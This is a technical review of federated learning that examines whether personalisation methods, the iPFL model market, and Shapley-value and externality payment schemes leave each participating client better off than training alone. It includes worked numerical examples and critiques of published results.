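Estimates of relevance are least accurate for the clients that most need help. If errors are independent and a client tests 19 equally good partners on 50 validation records, with each partner's predictions differing from its own in 20% of cases, the best partner will look about 11 points better by chance alone. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) examined text classification in federations of ten clients, the smallest of which had only about 20 training examples. For the worst-off client, Ditto achieved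 only 4% to 12% of federated averaging's improvement over local training, and changing λ by a factor of 100 made little difference.

Ditto did not leave these clients worse off than training alone, but they missed most of the gain they could have had. This result depends on how Naseer and colleagues scored the models. They tested each model on examples from the whole federation and counted it as an error when the model put other clients' examples into one of its own client's classes. If each model were tested only on its own client's data, a client with only one class could score perfectly by training alone, so it would gain nothing from federated averaging.

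### Trusting the shared model record by record

*FedeKD* (2026) still merges the clients' knowledge, but limits how much each client learns from it. Each client has a private model and a smaller proxy, and the server averages only the proxies. The private model then learns to imitate the averaged proxy, with less weight on records where the two models confidently disagree. The weight on a record is

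1/(1 + exp(βE))

where E is the disagreement on that record, in standard deviations above the average for the current batch, and β is normally 1. A record with average disagreement gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations above average gets 0.12.

Because the scale is relative, a typical record still gets a weight of about one half even if the proxy is wrong about nearly everything. Strong disagreement may also mean that the proxy contains information the client lacks, and the gate suppresses that information too.

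Across twelve image-classification settings with six clients each, FedeKD changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.3 points relative to local training, and the change was negative in eleven. On clothing images with the strongest skew, the worst-off client lost 2.1 points on average, compared with 77 points under federated averaging. FedeKD therefore prevents most of the harm, but it gives the average client in these settings no accuracy gain to offset the burden of joining.

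On two tasks that graded eye disease on a numerical scale, FedeKD reduced the average error in five of six settings, but the worst-off client still did clearly worse than when it trained alone. With the strongest skew, that client's error rose by 0.17 on one task and 0.22 on the other, compared with average errors from training alone of about 1.2 and 1.4, respectively. Part of this loss is due to chance, since the worst of six noisy measurements will usually look bad even if no client truly loses.

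The comparison with federated averaging makes FedeKD look better than it is, because five rounds of training are far too few for a shared model. The gate seems to help. With the strongest skew, removing it increased the average loss from under 1 point to between 3 and 6 points. For milder skews, the published results without the gate match those for federated averaging to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so these results can't show whether the gate helps.

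### Settings chosen for the average client

Arun Kumar A V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, start from the usual aim of personalised learning, which is to minimise a weighted sum of the clients' losses, each with its own model:

Σ p_c L_c(θ_c)

If the clients' models had nothing in common, minimising the sum of their losses would minimise each client's loss separately, and no client would be worse off. The conflict comes from what the clients share, including settings such as λ in Ditto, which controls how strongly each client's model is pulled towards the shared one. The value that gives the best average may be far too high for a client with plenty of unusual data. Mueller and Street followed common practice and chose several methods' settings by average validation performance.

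Arun Kumar A V and colleagues propose SAPE-FL, which pulls each client's model towards both the shared model and an average of sufficiently similar clients. Every client uses the same similarity threshold, 0.65. The server also gives less weight to clients that are less similar to the others. This protects the shared model from faulty updates, but it also reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data, whose own models are still pulled towards the shared one. Median aggregation had a similar effect on unusual Reddit users.

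SAPE-FL had higher mean accuracy than local training on all eight datasets, for example 82.1% against 77.5% on CIFAR-10. Two other personalised methods, FedAS and FedAFK, were slightly less accurate than local training on CIFAR-10. The main results are averages over clients, up to 100 on most tasks, so some clients may have done worse with SAPE-FL than training alone.

### More accurate and still worse off

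None of these methods includes the cost of sharing in its objective. A hospital that gains two points of accuracy from a personalised model, each worth $20,000, is still worse off for joining if the extra computing, legal work and privacy risk cost it more than $40,000.

Selective methods can add to clients' privacy risks and computing work. FedFomo and FedDES need clients to see each other's individual models. That rules out the secure aggregation that the drug companies in MELLODDY relied on, which reveals only the sum of the updates. FedDES exchanges models only once, so an attacker cannot study how they change from round to round, but might still reconstruct some training data from a finished model. Clients could add noise to the models they send, but Tsoy and colleagues warn that this can cancel the whole benefit of collaborating. SP-CACW requires a client's partners to compute a gradient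 for it in every round. If all 20 members of a federation used it, each would have to compute gradients for 19 others.

*Specialized federated learning using a mixture of experts* (2020) lets a client keep sensitive records out of the federation. The client uses all its records to train a local specialist and a gate that combines it with the shared model, but only the records it has opted in help to train the shared model. A client can withhold all its records and still use the shared model. That client gives up no privacy by taking part, but if many clients did the same, the shared model would have little data to train on.

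### Keeping a local model as a fallback

A client can protect its accuracy more simply by also training a local model and deploying whichever model does better on validation records. If it could measure accuracy perfectly, it would never deploy a model less accurate than its local one. The rates in Mueller and Street's table would then measure how often clients gain nothing from a method, since those clients would use their local models instead.

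A client that uses validation data to choose between its local model and the personalised one can still choose the worse model, because the validation set is finite. Suppose the two models differ in correctness on 20% of cases and the client has 200 validation records. The measured difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the personalised model is truly 10 points worse, the client will almost never choose it, but if it is 1 point worse, the client will choose it about 38% of the time. The expected loss in accuracy is greatest when the personalised model is about 2.4 points worse, and even then it is only about half a point. With 2,000 records, the maximum is less than 0.2 points.

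A cautious client could switch only if the personalised model performs better by a clear margin on its validation records. Requiring a 5.2-point margin in this example keeps the chance of adopting a worse model below 5%. But about three quarters of the time, the client would then reject a personalised model that is truly 3 points better. A client with only 20 examples can also hardly spare any from training to use for validation.

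The fallback applies to whole models, so it cannot correct individual predictions. On DomainNet, a client that always knew when to prefer its local model could have raised FML's gain from 4.0 to 12.6 points. Clients don't know this in advance, so the routers and gates described above try to predict it.

A client that falls back to its own model also doesn't regain the utility it lost by joining. Suppose a hospital sees a 60% chance that collaboration will give it a better model, worth 5 units of utility, and a 40% chance that it will end up using its own. Joining lowers its utility by 2 units either way. The hospital's expected utility is 0.6 × 5 − 2 = +1, so joining is individually rational at the interim stage. But there is a 40% chance that it will finish 2 units worse off with the same model it started with, so the ex post guarantee fails. Exchanging finished models only once, as in FedDES,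 reduces communication, but a hospital still reveals its model before it can test whether the others' models help.

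## How can payments between clients leave each of them with a gain?

A client that loses by sharing its model could still gain overall if the clients that use the model paid it enough. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea in iPFL (inclusive and incentivized personalized federated learning), a market where a client can buy the use of other clients' models, sell the use of its own, or do both. As defined earlier, the client's utility in each round is its collaboration gain minus its sharing costs and its net payment.

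### One round of the market

1. At the start, every client receives the same initial model, trains it on its own data, and reports three numbers to the server: its number of records N, its eagerness for data K and its sharing cost c.
2. In each round, every client uploads its current model, and the server measures the distance between each pair of models.
3. The server chooses whose models each client will import.
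4. The server works out what each client has to pay or will receive.
5. A client that accepts the bill receives one set of parameters, which is its own model shifted towards the imported ones. It then trains on its own data, with a penalty for moving far from those parameters. A client that refuses the bill leaves and keeps the best model it has had so far.

The penalty in step 5 works like Ditto's, except that each client has its own centre instead of a common one. Clients never see one another's models, but the server sees all of them, so iPFL cannot use secure aggregation.

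In step 3, the server looks at partner j's marginal gain for client i, meaning the part of i's collaboration gain that would disappear if i stopped importing j's model. The import is worthwhile if

marginal gain > cⱼ + Dᵢⱼ, where Dᵢⱼ = λ(Nⱼ/Nᵢ)d(θᵢ, θⱼ)

Here d is the distance between the two models, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The difference term D makes the server favour partners whose models resemble the client's.

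Checking every combination of partners would take too long in a large federation, so the server adds them one at a time. A partner's marginal gain shrinks as the client imports more data. For each partner, the server calculates a threshold, which is the total amount of imported data at which the marginal gain would fall to cⱼ + Dᵢⱼ. It then adds partners from the highest threshold to the lowest and stops when the next addition would bring the total up to or past that partner's threshold. At that point, adding or removing any one partner would not improve the result, though a different combination might.

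For each import, the buyer pays the seller the marginal gain minus the difference term. The seller's cost helps determine whether a sale happens but is not used to calculate the price.

### A buyer with three possible sellers

Suppose a buyer has 100 records and a K of 100. Seller A has 500 records and seller B has 300. Importing both models gives the buyer a gain of

√(100/100) − √(100/900) = 0.667

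Without A, the gain would be 0.5, so A's marginal gain is 0.167. Without B, the gain would be 0.592, so B's marginal gain is 0.075. The buyer would pay these amounts if all the models were identical. The amounts in the table also include difference terms and sharing costs.

| Seller | Marginal gain | Difference term | Payment | Sharing cost | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
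| B | 0.075 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The thresholds are about 1,035 records for A and 1,025 for B, so the server adds A and then B, bringing the total to 800 records. A third seller, C, has 400 records, but its model is so different from the buyer's that its cost and difference term add up to 0.20. C's threshold is about 600 records, and adding C would bring the total to 1,200, so the server leaves C out. The buyer pays 0.162 in total and keeps 0.505.

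### Why no client has negative utility

Zhang and colleagues prove that every client's utility is at least zero in every round. One can check the selling and buying sides separately.

A seller always receives more than its sharing cost. The last partner the server adds has a threshold above the final total of imported data, and every earlier partner's threshold is at least as high. Every chosen partner's marginal gain is therefore still above its cost plus its difference term. The payment is the marginal gain minus the difference term, so it exceeds the cost.

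A buyer never pays more than its total gain, because it pays each partner at most what that partner would add if it joined last. When the chosen partners join one at a time, the amounts they add sum to the total gain, and because returns diminish, each adds at least as much as it would if it joined last. In the example, A adds 0.592 when it joins first, but its payment is calculated from the 0.167 it adds when it joins second, and the buyer keeps the difference.

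A client that both buys and sells gets the sum of two amounts that are each at least zero.

But the buyer's share of the benefit can be very small. With only one seller, the marginal gain is the whole gain. If A were the only seller in the example, the buyer would gain 0.592, pay 0.542 and keep 0.05, which is the difference term. With identical models, it would keep nothing. The scheme would still be individually rational by this definition, but the utility formula leaves out staff time and legal review, and a hospital in that position would lose by joining once it counted either.

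Competition between sellers shifts the benefit to the buyer. When B enters the market, the payment A receives falls from 0.542 to 0.117, so sellers have a reason to keep similar clients out.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared iPFL with seven other methods, including federated averaging, Ditto, FedAMP and FedFomo, in nine classification settings. Six settings came from dividing CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images among clients, each in three ways. The other three used images in several visual styles, handwritten characters and lines from Shakespeare. iPFL had the highest average utility in all nine settings, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods. Every client had positive utility under iPFL in the three settings where Zhang and colleagues plotted utility by client.

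These utilities come from the same formula as the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software behaves as the theorem says it should. The payments sum to zero across clients, so they cannot explain iPFL's higher average utility. That advantage comes entirely from how the server chooses who imports from whom. Of the methods compared, only iPFL takes this utility into account in that choice.

The accuracy results are better evidence of a real benefit. In the financial experiment described earlier, iPFL's clearest improvement was on NWGI, where it scored 56.3%, 13 points above local training. On TFNS, it beat local training by 2.8 points, about the size of the spread. On FIQA, where federated averaging did worse than local training, iPFL scored 85.5%, only 1.5 points above local training and well within the spread.

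A second experiment with language models had three clients with financial data (NWGI) and five with programming exercises. iPFL raised accuracy on the financial task from 50.6% with local training to 53.1%, and the share of programming tests passed from 13.5% to 15.9%. Its average utility was 208.1, compared with 137.7 for pFedGraph, which also chooses partners for each client, and 58.2 for the other methods.

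Zhang and colleagues report that in this second setting, the other methods gave some clients lower utility than local training did. The formula subtracts a sharing cost from a client's utility for every other client that imports its model, but under these methods the client receives no payment in return. Suppose all seven other members use a client's model, at a sharing cost of 0.1 each. If the client's K is a quarter of its number of records, its gain cannot exceed 0.5, so its utility is at most −0.2. A client's utility can therefore be negative even if its personalised model is much more accurate than its local one. Since average utility was still positive, payments from the clients that gained most could have brought everyone above zero without changing the training method.

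In the purely financial setting, all five methods that Zhang and colleagues list besides iPFL, including federated averaging and FedAMP, have an average utility of 45.9, probably because the calculation treats each of them as sharing every model with every client. The paper's text puts iPFL's advantage in utility at 58.3, but the table gives 96.5 for iPFL against 45.9 for the others, a difference of 50.6.

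Zhang and colleagues also simulated a market of 12 clients over 20 rounds. Some clients only bought models, some only sold them, some did both, and one tried to sell a model with random parameters. The buyers paid for better models, the sellers earned money, and nobody bought the random model. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker corrupted its updates in one of four ways, such as reversing their signs. Of the five methods compared, only iPFL reduced the attacker's utility while preserving the honest clients' accuracy.

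This protection comes from the difference term, since a corrupted model is usually far from all the others. But an honest client with unusual data may also have a model far from the others. It would then sell and earn little, even if its data covered cases that the other clients' data lacked.

### Records that count the same but help differently

The collaboration gain does not account for whose records a model learns from. Procaccia and colleagues tested whether this matters by training classifiers on handwritten characters from two clients. They varied each client's share of the records while holding the total fixed, with 100 repetitions. At every total they tested, error on the first client's data fell as that client's share rose.

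iPFL takes some account of this through the difference term, which lowers the price of a distant model. But the discount raises the buyer's calculated utility, because the formula rules out negative transfer. If A's model actually made the buyer's predictions worse, the buyer's utility in the example would still be 0.505.

Similarity can also be a misleading sign of a partner's value, because a model that resembles the buyer's may have learned much the same things and have little to add.

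### Paying again in every round

iPFL calculates gains, costs and payments afresh in each round and adds them up. Over 20 rounds, the buyer in the example would pay 3.2 and have a total utility of 10.1. But it ends up with only one model. If that model stops improving after round 8, the formula still credits the buyer with a gain of 0.667 in each of the remaining 12 rounds, while the buyer goes on paying 0.162 each time for nothing.

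The client's best response is to leave after round 8 with its best model, which iPFL allows. Being able to leave also limits the loss from a bad purchase. The buyer pays before it receives the new parameters, but it can test the resulting model on held-out records and leave if the model hasn't improved. It therefore loses at most one or two rounds' payments, though it can't take back the models it has already uploaded.

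Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a static federation, where clients' data, needs and willingness to participate stay the same throughout training. If a client leaves, the prices the others pay change. In the example, B's departure would raise A's price from 0.117 to 0.542 and lower the buyer's utility from 0.505 to 0.05. The theorem would still hold, since it covers each round separately, but a buyer that had budgeted for 20 rounds at the old price might not be able to afford the new one.

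### How a client can profit by lying

Zhang and colleagues call iPFL truthful, but they prove only that a client cannot gain within a round by overstating its sharing cost. Since the price does not depend on the seller's cost, a seller that exaggerates its cost can only lose profitable sales. In one test, a client's utility fell from 617.3 to zero when it doubled its reported cost.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a client that understates its cost may sell its model too cheaply, but it can also profit by taking a sale from a rival. Suppose the buyer from the example meets two sellers with 500 records each, whose models are identical to the buyer's. Their sharing costs are 0.11 and 0.12. If the buyer imported both models, each would have a marginal gain of 0.107, which is below either seller's cost, so the server chooses only the seller with the lower cost. That seller receives the whole gain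 of 0.592 and makes a profit of 0.482, while the other gets nothing.

If the second seller falsely claims a cost of 0.10, the server ranks it first and then stops, and the seller makes a profit of 0.472. If both sellers claim a cost of 0.10, the server chooses both and each receives 0.107, so both lose money.

Buyers have a reason to understate how much they want data, because payments increase with the reported K. If the buyer in the first example reported a K of 64 instead of 100, it would still receive both A's and B's models and its true gain would be unchanged, but its total payment would fall from 0.162 to 0.113. Neither the truthfulness theorem nor the lying tests cover this kind of misreporting.

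A client that lies about how much data it has can leave other clients worse off than if they had stayed out. Zhang and colleagues prove that no client will import a model whose owner claims an infinite number of records, because the difference term grows with the claimed number while the gain is bounded. In their tests, a client that reported a tenth, half or ten times its true number of records lost utility each time.

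However, a seller can gain by doubling the number of records it reports. If B reported 600 records instead of 300, the server would add it first and then have no room for A. As the only seller, B would receive 0.562 instead of 0.045. The buyer would benefit from only 300 records, worth 0.5, so its true utility would be −0.062. The guarantee that no client loses therefore depends on honest reports of data size. A client that also buys models has some reason to be honest, because the server uses the same number to combine the models it imports, but a client that only sells does not.

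Some newer designs for model markets include checks on what the seller delivers. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) lets the buyer accept or reject the model after delivery. In *LLM eBay* (2026), a market for fine-tuned language models, each seller describes its model's writing style as a list of numbers, and the platform runs the verification. In the default version, sellers also don't set the prices. In a federation, the server could similarly test each imported model on some of the buyer's held-out records, but the buyer would have to reveal those records or do the testing itself.

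Procaccia and colleagues get clients to report truthfully by refunding their labelling costs. Clients describe their data distributions, a planner decides how many records each must label, and each client receives its labelling cost plus a fixed amount. A client therefore cannot save money by lying, and reporting honestly ensures that it reaches its target accuracy.

The planner must know each client's cost per record, and someone has to fund the refunds. The planner can recover some of the money by making the fixed amount negative, so that it works as an entry fee. A client would accept a fee up to what it would cost to reach the same accuracy alone. But the planner has to set the fees without using the clients' reports, so the fees generally won't match the refunds. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for two clients and under some technical conditions, no other truthful payment rule works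 with their approximate method if payments depend on a client's report only through the resulting contributions. They conclude that truthfulness and near-efficiency together require some outside money or cost sharing.

iPFL balances its budget exactly, but it does so without full truthfulness or a guarantee of maximum social welfare. That is consistent with the impossibility results described in the first section.

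### Tokens for joining a cluster

*IP-FL* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses tokens instead of direct payments for models. The server keeps a separate model for each of several clusters, and every client starts with the same number of tokens. In each round, a client tests the cluster models on its own records and spends tokens on bids to help train those that fit. The server estimates each bidder's contribution with an approximate Shapley value, then admits the best contributors and some clients chosen at random. After training, it divides the tokens among the participants according to their rank. If a cluster's accuracy has improved too little, clients get some of their tokens back. Each client's personalised model is an average of the cluster models, weighted by how well they fit its data.

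IP-FL is meant to stop clients from leaving, but Khan and colleagues count a client as satisfied if its personalised model is more accurate than one from federated averaging. A client that scored 90% with local training, 70% with federated averaging and 80% with IP-FL would count as satisfied, even though it would be more accurate training alone.

In one experiment, half the images of handwritten letters were upright and half were rotated by 90 degrees. No clients would have left IP-FL by this standard, but none would have left Ditto either. Ditto makes no payments and was only 0.6 points less accurate than IP-FL. The counts of departures are doubtful, because the count for a method called FedProto is also zero, although its average accuracy was 29 points below that of federated averaging.

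Khan and colleagues also ran IP-FL with the incentives switched off, which lowered accuracy in most cases, by about 11 points in one. But in that version the clients chose clusters at random. The comparison therefore shows the value of choosing a suitable cluster, which a client would want to do for its own accuracy even without tokens.

Their theoretical case for joining a cluster is also too optimistic. They assume that each client estimates an average, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's model. For a cluster of M clients with n records each, they conclude that training together beats training alone if σ² < Mμ/(2n), in the notation used earlier. This condition would make any cluster worthwhile once it is large enough.

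The calculation assumes that the other clients' differences from a given client are independent and so cancel out as the cluster grows. But if that client is unusual, all the others differ from it in the same direction, and this part of the error does not cancel. Including it gives Donahue and Kleinberg's condition, σ² < μ/n, which does not depend on the number of clients. With μ = 10, σ² = 1 and ten clients with 25 records each, a client meets Khan and colleagues' condition for joining, but joining would raise its expected error from 0.4 to 0.94.

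### Letting clients buy the finished model

A client that finds training too expensive might still pay for the trained model. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* that lets each client help train a shared model, buy it once it is finished, or do neither. The buyers' payments fund rewards for the clients that train, and a non-profit platform covers any shortfall. In tests on a hardware prototype, the scheme raised social welfare by up to 352% over existing mechanisms and cut the platform's extra spending by up to 93%.

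Li and colleagues recognise that extra participants can make the shared model worse. For clients of equal size, their error formula has the same form as Donahue and Kleinberg's. But they set the payoff from doing neither to zero, which ignores the model a client could train alone.

This omission can change whether the payments cover the rewards. Suppose the shared model is worth 10 to every client and helping to train it costs 12. If staying out is worth nothing, a buyer will pay up to 10 and a participant needs a reward of only 2, so one buyer can fund five participants. If each client can instead train a local model worth 7 after costs, a buyer will pay at most 3 and a participant needs at least 9, so it takes three buyers to fund one participant.

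## Do payments that reward contribution fairly also keep every client in?

In iPFL, the price of a model depends on what it adds for one buyer. A payment scheme can instead try to divide the whole federation's benefit so that each client receives the part its data created. If the division were fair, we might expect every client to stay. The usual measure of a client's part is the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value with three hospitals

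If clients join the federation one at a time, each gets credit for the amount its data adds to the total benefit when it joins. A client's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible joining order.

Suppose hospital A contributes 3,000 records and hospitals B and C contribute 1,000 each, and every record is equally useful to all three. Under Alkarmi and colleagues' formula with β = 1, a model trained on S thousand records is worth 1 − 1/(1 + S) to each hospital. Its total value to the three hospitals is 1.5 with 1,000 records, 2 with 2,000, 2.25 with 3,000, 2.4 with 4,000 and 2.5 with all 5,000.

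| Joining order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 2.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| B, C, A | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| C, B, A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Average | 1.217 | 0.642 | 0.642 |

Hospital A supplies 60% of the records but gets only 49% of the credit, because returns diminish.

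The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null player. Efficiency means the credits add up to the total benefit. Symmetry means clients whose data always adds the same amount get the same credit. Linearity means a client's credits for two tasks add up to its credit for both together. The null player condition means a client whose data never adds anything gets no credit.

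Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires knowing the benefit from every subset of clients. With 20 clients there are more than a million subsets, and if the benefit is measured accuracy, each one may require training a model. Larger federations therefore estimate it from a sample of subsets.

### Paying each client its Shapley share

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, turn this into a payment rule. Each client receives its Shapley value minus the direct benefit it already gets from the model:

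pᵢ = φᵢ − aᵢ

where φᵢ is the Shapley value. In the example, the model is worth 0.833 to each hospital, so A receives 0.383 and B and C each pay half of that. The payments always sum to zero, because the Shapley values add up to the total direct benefit. After the payment, a client's utility is its Shapley value minus the cost of its data.

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) proves that when every client gets the model unconditionally, the client with the lowest cost can be the only one that contributes data. Under the Shapley rule, a client that contributes nothing has a Shapley value of zero and must pay the full value of the model, so it gains nothing from free-riding. Murhekar and colleagues prove that the scheme has Nash equilibria under mild conditions and report that it was fairer and more efficient than the alternatives they tested.

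According to Alkarmi and colleagues, this scheme's original individual rationality condition required only that a client's utility be at least zero. Any equilibrium meets that condition, since a client can always contribute nothing.

The rule also rewards clients for registering more than once. Suppose B and C are one hospital using two accounts, which together receive a credit of 1.283. If the hospital registered once with its 2,000 records, and the benefit to be divided stayed the same, it would receive 1.125. Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, show that Shapley payments lead clients to split their data in this way at equilibrium, which slows training. In their bounds, the number of synchronisations required grows with the ¾ power of the number of accounts, so 16 times as many accounts would need 8 times as many synchronisations.

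Qi and Zhu compare this with paying each client only what it would add by joining last. A client would then receive less by splitting into two accounts, which would get 0.1 each, than the 0.25 it would get with a single account. But these payments don't balance the budget, since in the example they would distribute only 0.7 of the total benefit of 2.5.

### Why clients contribute too much

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that Shapley payments never maximize social welfare at an equilibrium where every client contributes some but not all of its data.

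Suppose three identical hospitals can each collect as many records as they like, at a cost of 0.03 per 1,000. Welfare is highest when each contributes 3,000, because with 9,000 records in total, the value of further data to the three hospitals combined equals its cost of 0.03 per 1,000.

The Shapley value is higher for the same data because it averages over the orders in which hospitals could join. A hospital's 1,000 additional records are worth 0.03 if it joins last, 0.061 if it joins second and 0.188 if it joins first. The average is 0.093, about three times the cost, so every hospital has a reason to contribute more. They reach equilibrium at about 5,900 records each. The model is better, but each hospital's utility is 0.77 instead of 0.81 because the additional records cost more than they are worth.

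The general proof uses the same comparison. In most joining orders, a client enters a federation smaller than the full one, where data is scarcer and so more valuable, so the average over all orders is always above the data's value in the full federation. Alkarmi and colleagues found higher contributions and lower welfare under Shapley payments in every case they calculated, using three identical clients, seven cost levels and three values of β. The difference in welfare was largest when the model's value rose fastest with data.

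### The externality mechanism

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others, such as the benefit other hospitals get when one labels more scans. To make clients take these effects into account, Alkarmi and colleagues adapt a mechanism from the economics of public goods that goes back to work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1979.

1. Each client sends the server a proposed contribution for every client, including itself, and a price for every client's data.
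2. A fixed rule turns all the proposals into actual contributions and payments. The rule sets the prices a client faces using only the other clients' proposals, so the client cannot move them in its own favour.
3. At equilibrium, the price a client pays for data equals what a little more of that data would be worth to it. Clients that value the data more pay more.

The resulting payment has two parts:

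pᵢ = γᵢsᵢ − tᵢDᵢ

The mechanism reimburses client i's data cost, γᵢsᵢ, and then taxes its benefit. Dᵢ is the amount of useful data behind client i's model, with every client's records weighted by their relevance to client i, and tᵢ is the value to client i of one more unit of that data. Procaccia and colleagues also reimburse costs, but their planner may need outside money, whereas here the taxes cover the reimbursements exactly.

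For the three identical hospitals, the equilibrium is the welfare optimum of 3,000 records each. One more unit is worth 0.01 to each hospital, so the tax is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. This equals the hospital's data cost, so no money changes hands. In general, the three hospitals' prices for a unit of data add up to what it costs to collect, which is why the mechanism maximizes welfare.

The guarantee holds only if at least three clients, including the owner, value each client's data, so it doesn't cover a federation of two hospitals. Mechanisms of this type usually set a client's price from the proposals of two others, which would explain the minimum of three.

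### When does each scheme beat training alone?

Both schemes give identical clients at least as much as they would get by training alone. Each of the three hospitals would get 0.684 alone, 0.77 under Shapley payments and 0.81 under the externality mechanism.

The proof for Shapley payments considers a client that contributes exactly as much data as it would use alone. It comes first in 1/n of the possible joining orders, and in those orders its data gives all n clients a model as good as the one it could train alone. Averaged over all orders, this credit equals the full value of the client's own local model, and the other orders can only add to it. The client has the same data cost as it would outside, so it cannot be worse off than if it trained alone. At equilibrium, it does at least as well as it would with this contribution.

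This argument fails if a client's data is less useful to the others than to the client itself. Suppose hospital C adds so much privacy noise to the records it shares that each is worth only a tenth as much to A and B as one of their own. C can use its own records without noise, and A's and B's records are fully useful to everyone. All three still pay 0.03 per 1,000 records.

| Hospital C | Training alone | Shapley payments | Externality mechanism |
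|---|---|---|---|
| Records contributed or used | 4,800 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Value of its model | 0.827 | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Data cost | −0.143 | −0.224 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | −0.333 | −0.090 |
| Utility | 0.684 | 0.396 | 0.810 |

Under Shapley payments, C gets an excellent model but has an IR gap of −0.29, so it should leave, even though its utility of 0.396 would have passed the original test of being at least zero. Training alone, C keeps the whole value of its own data. In the federation, it gets full credit for that value only in the orders where it joins first, because otherwise A's or B's data has already provided part of it. The credit C earns for helping A and B is too small to make up the difference.

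Under the externality mechanism, C contributes nothing, since A and B can supply data that is equally useful to C and much more useful to each other. C simply pays for the model. (The theorem formally covers only cases where every client contributes something, but the same reasoning works here.)

The proof is easiest to follow with β = 1. If a client joins and its model is worth a, its tax is a(1 − a), which leaves it a utility of a². A client training alone collects data until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. If the resulting model is worth a, the total data cost is also a(1 − a), and the client's utility is again a². So joining is worthwhile exactly when the model a client gets by joining is at least as good as the one it would train alone.

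At the welfare optimum, every client has at least as much useful data as it would have gathered alone, provided nobody's data harms anyone. The federation collects data from each client until the cost of one more sample equals its value to all the clients together. The sample's value to that client alone is then no higher than its cost, so the client would not gain by collecting more for itself.

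The proof also assumes that clients use only some of their data, both alone and in the federation. A hospital with a fixed archive of labelled records might use all of them, and then the published theorem doesn't apply.

In a simulation with three clients, Alkarmi and colleagues found negative IR gaps under Shapley payments even when all the clients' data was beneficial. They give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Their general one is that the scheme overcharges a client whose data is of narrow use compared with the benefit it receives, as happens to C. For one simulated case, they say the scheme underpays a client that contributes a lot and gets little back. The general explanation is more convincing. If others' data were useless to a client, its credit would include the full value of its own model in every joining order, plus something for helping the others, so it could not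 do worse than it would alone.

### The price in fairness

The externality mechanism keeps C in the federation by giving it more than its contribution would earn. Alkarmi and colleagues compare benefit with contribution using reciprocity, which is a client's total benefit (the value of its model plus its payment) divided by its Shapley value. They report the lowest ratio among the clients.

Shapley payments always give a reciprocity of 1. The externality mechanism also gives 1 when clients are identical and contribute equal amounts. In a case where the clients' data differed in relevance, its reciprocity was 0.801, and one client received 1.39 times its Shapley value. In another case, where one client's data also slightly harmed another client, its reciprocity was 0.678, and one client received 3.4 times its Shapley value.

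In the example with hospital C, A and B each receive 70% of their Shapley value, while C has a Shapley value of zero and a total benefit of 0.81. A and B are still better off than alone, so they have no reason to leave. They might well still object, and could prefer a federation without C if its terms were better. In this case the terms would not be better, because C's tax covers part of A and B's data costs.

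Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the externality outcomes by maximising welfare directly, without having clients exchange proposals. They leave the question of how real clients would find the equilibrium to future work. This could be difficult, since each hospital would have to know how much every other hospital's data is worth to it.

### Why did identical clients leave in the digit experiment?

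The simulation in which three clients each held 400 handwritten digits seems to contradict the theorem about identical clients. When each image cost 0.001, all three clients preferred the federation under both schemes. When each image cost 0.01, some opted out under Shapley payments, although their data was alike.

Alkarmi and colleagues explain that additional images no longer improved accuracy enough to justify their cost. But that is a reason to contribute fewer images, which a client could do without leaving.

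The theorem applies only at a Nash equilibrium, which the simulation had probably not reached. Each client started by contributing 150 images. At the higher cost, these came to 1.5, while a model with perfect accuracy is worth only 1. With equal contributions, each client's utility was therefore −0.5 at best, and it could have got zero by contributing nothing. The clients then adjusted their contributions step by step, estimating the effect of small changes from the accuracy of trained models, which varies by chance. Social welfare was still fluctuating during these adjustments.

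Another possible cause is that the proof assumes a model with no data has zero value, but guessing gets about 10% of digits right. If the Shapley values divide only the improvement over guessing, each client's credit is 0.1 lower than the proof requires. Sampling error is a less likely cause, because three clients can join in only six orders and the simulation drew an order 300 times.

The comparison also favoured the externality mechanism. Alkarmi and colleagues found its outcome by searching a grid of contributions for the highest welfare, so its clients never had to reach that outcome by adjusting their contributions. The experiment is weak evidence that Shapley payments drive out identical clients at equilibrium, but it does suggest that a federation could lose members before reaching equilibrium, since a hospital that is losing money may not wait for the others to adjust.

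### Should a harmful client leave?

Alkarmi and colleagues also allow negative weights, which mean that one client's data makes another's model worse, as could happen if hospitals follow different clinical protocols. They prove that if every client contributes some data at the optimum, a client's IR gap under the externality mechanism is negative exactly when a little more of its data would harm the others on balance.

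The reason follows from the earlier proof. The mechanism now treats harm to others as part of the cost of a client's data. Suppose data costs a client 0.03 per unit and does net harm of 0.01 per unit. The federation stops collecting it when one more unit is worth only 0.04 to the client. With β = 1, the client's model is then worth 0.80 and its utility is 0.64. Alone, the client would ignore the harm, build a model worth 0.827 and have a utility of 0.684, so it leaves.

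Shapley payments work differently because they also depend on how the other clients' data affects the client being paid. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated four clients and varied how much one client's data helped or harmed the other three. When the others' data slightly harmed this client, Shapley payments compensated it and kept it in, even if its own data mildly harmed them. When the others' data helped this client, it stayed only if its own data helped them by more than a certain amount.

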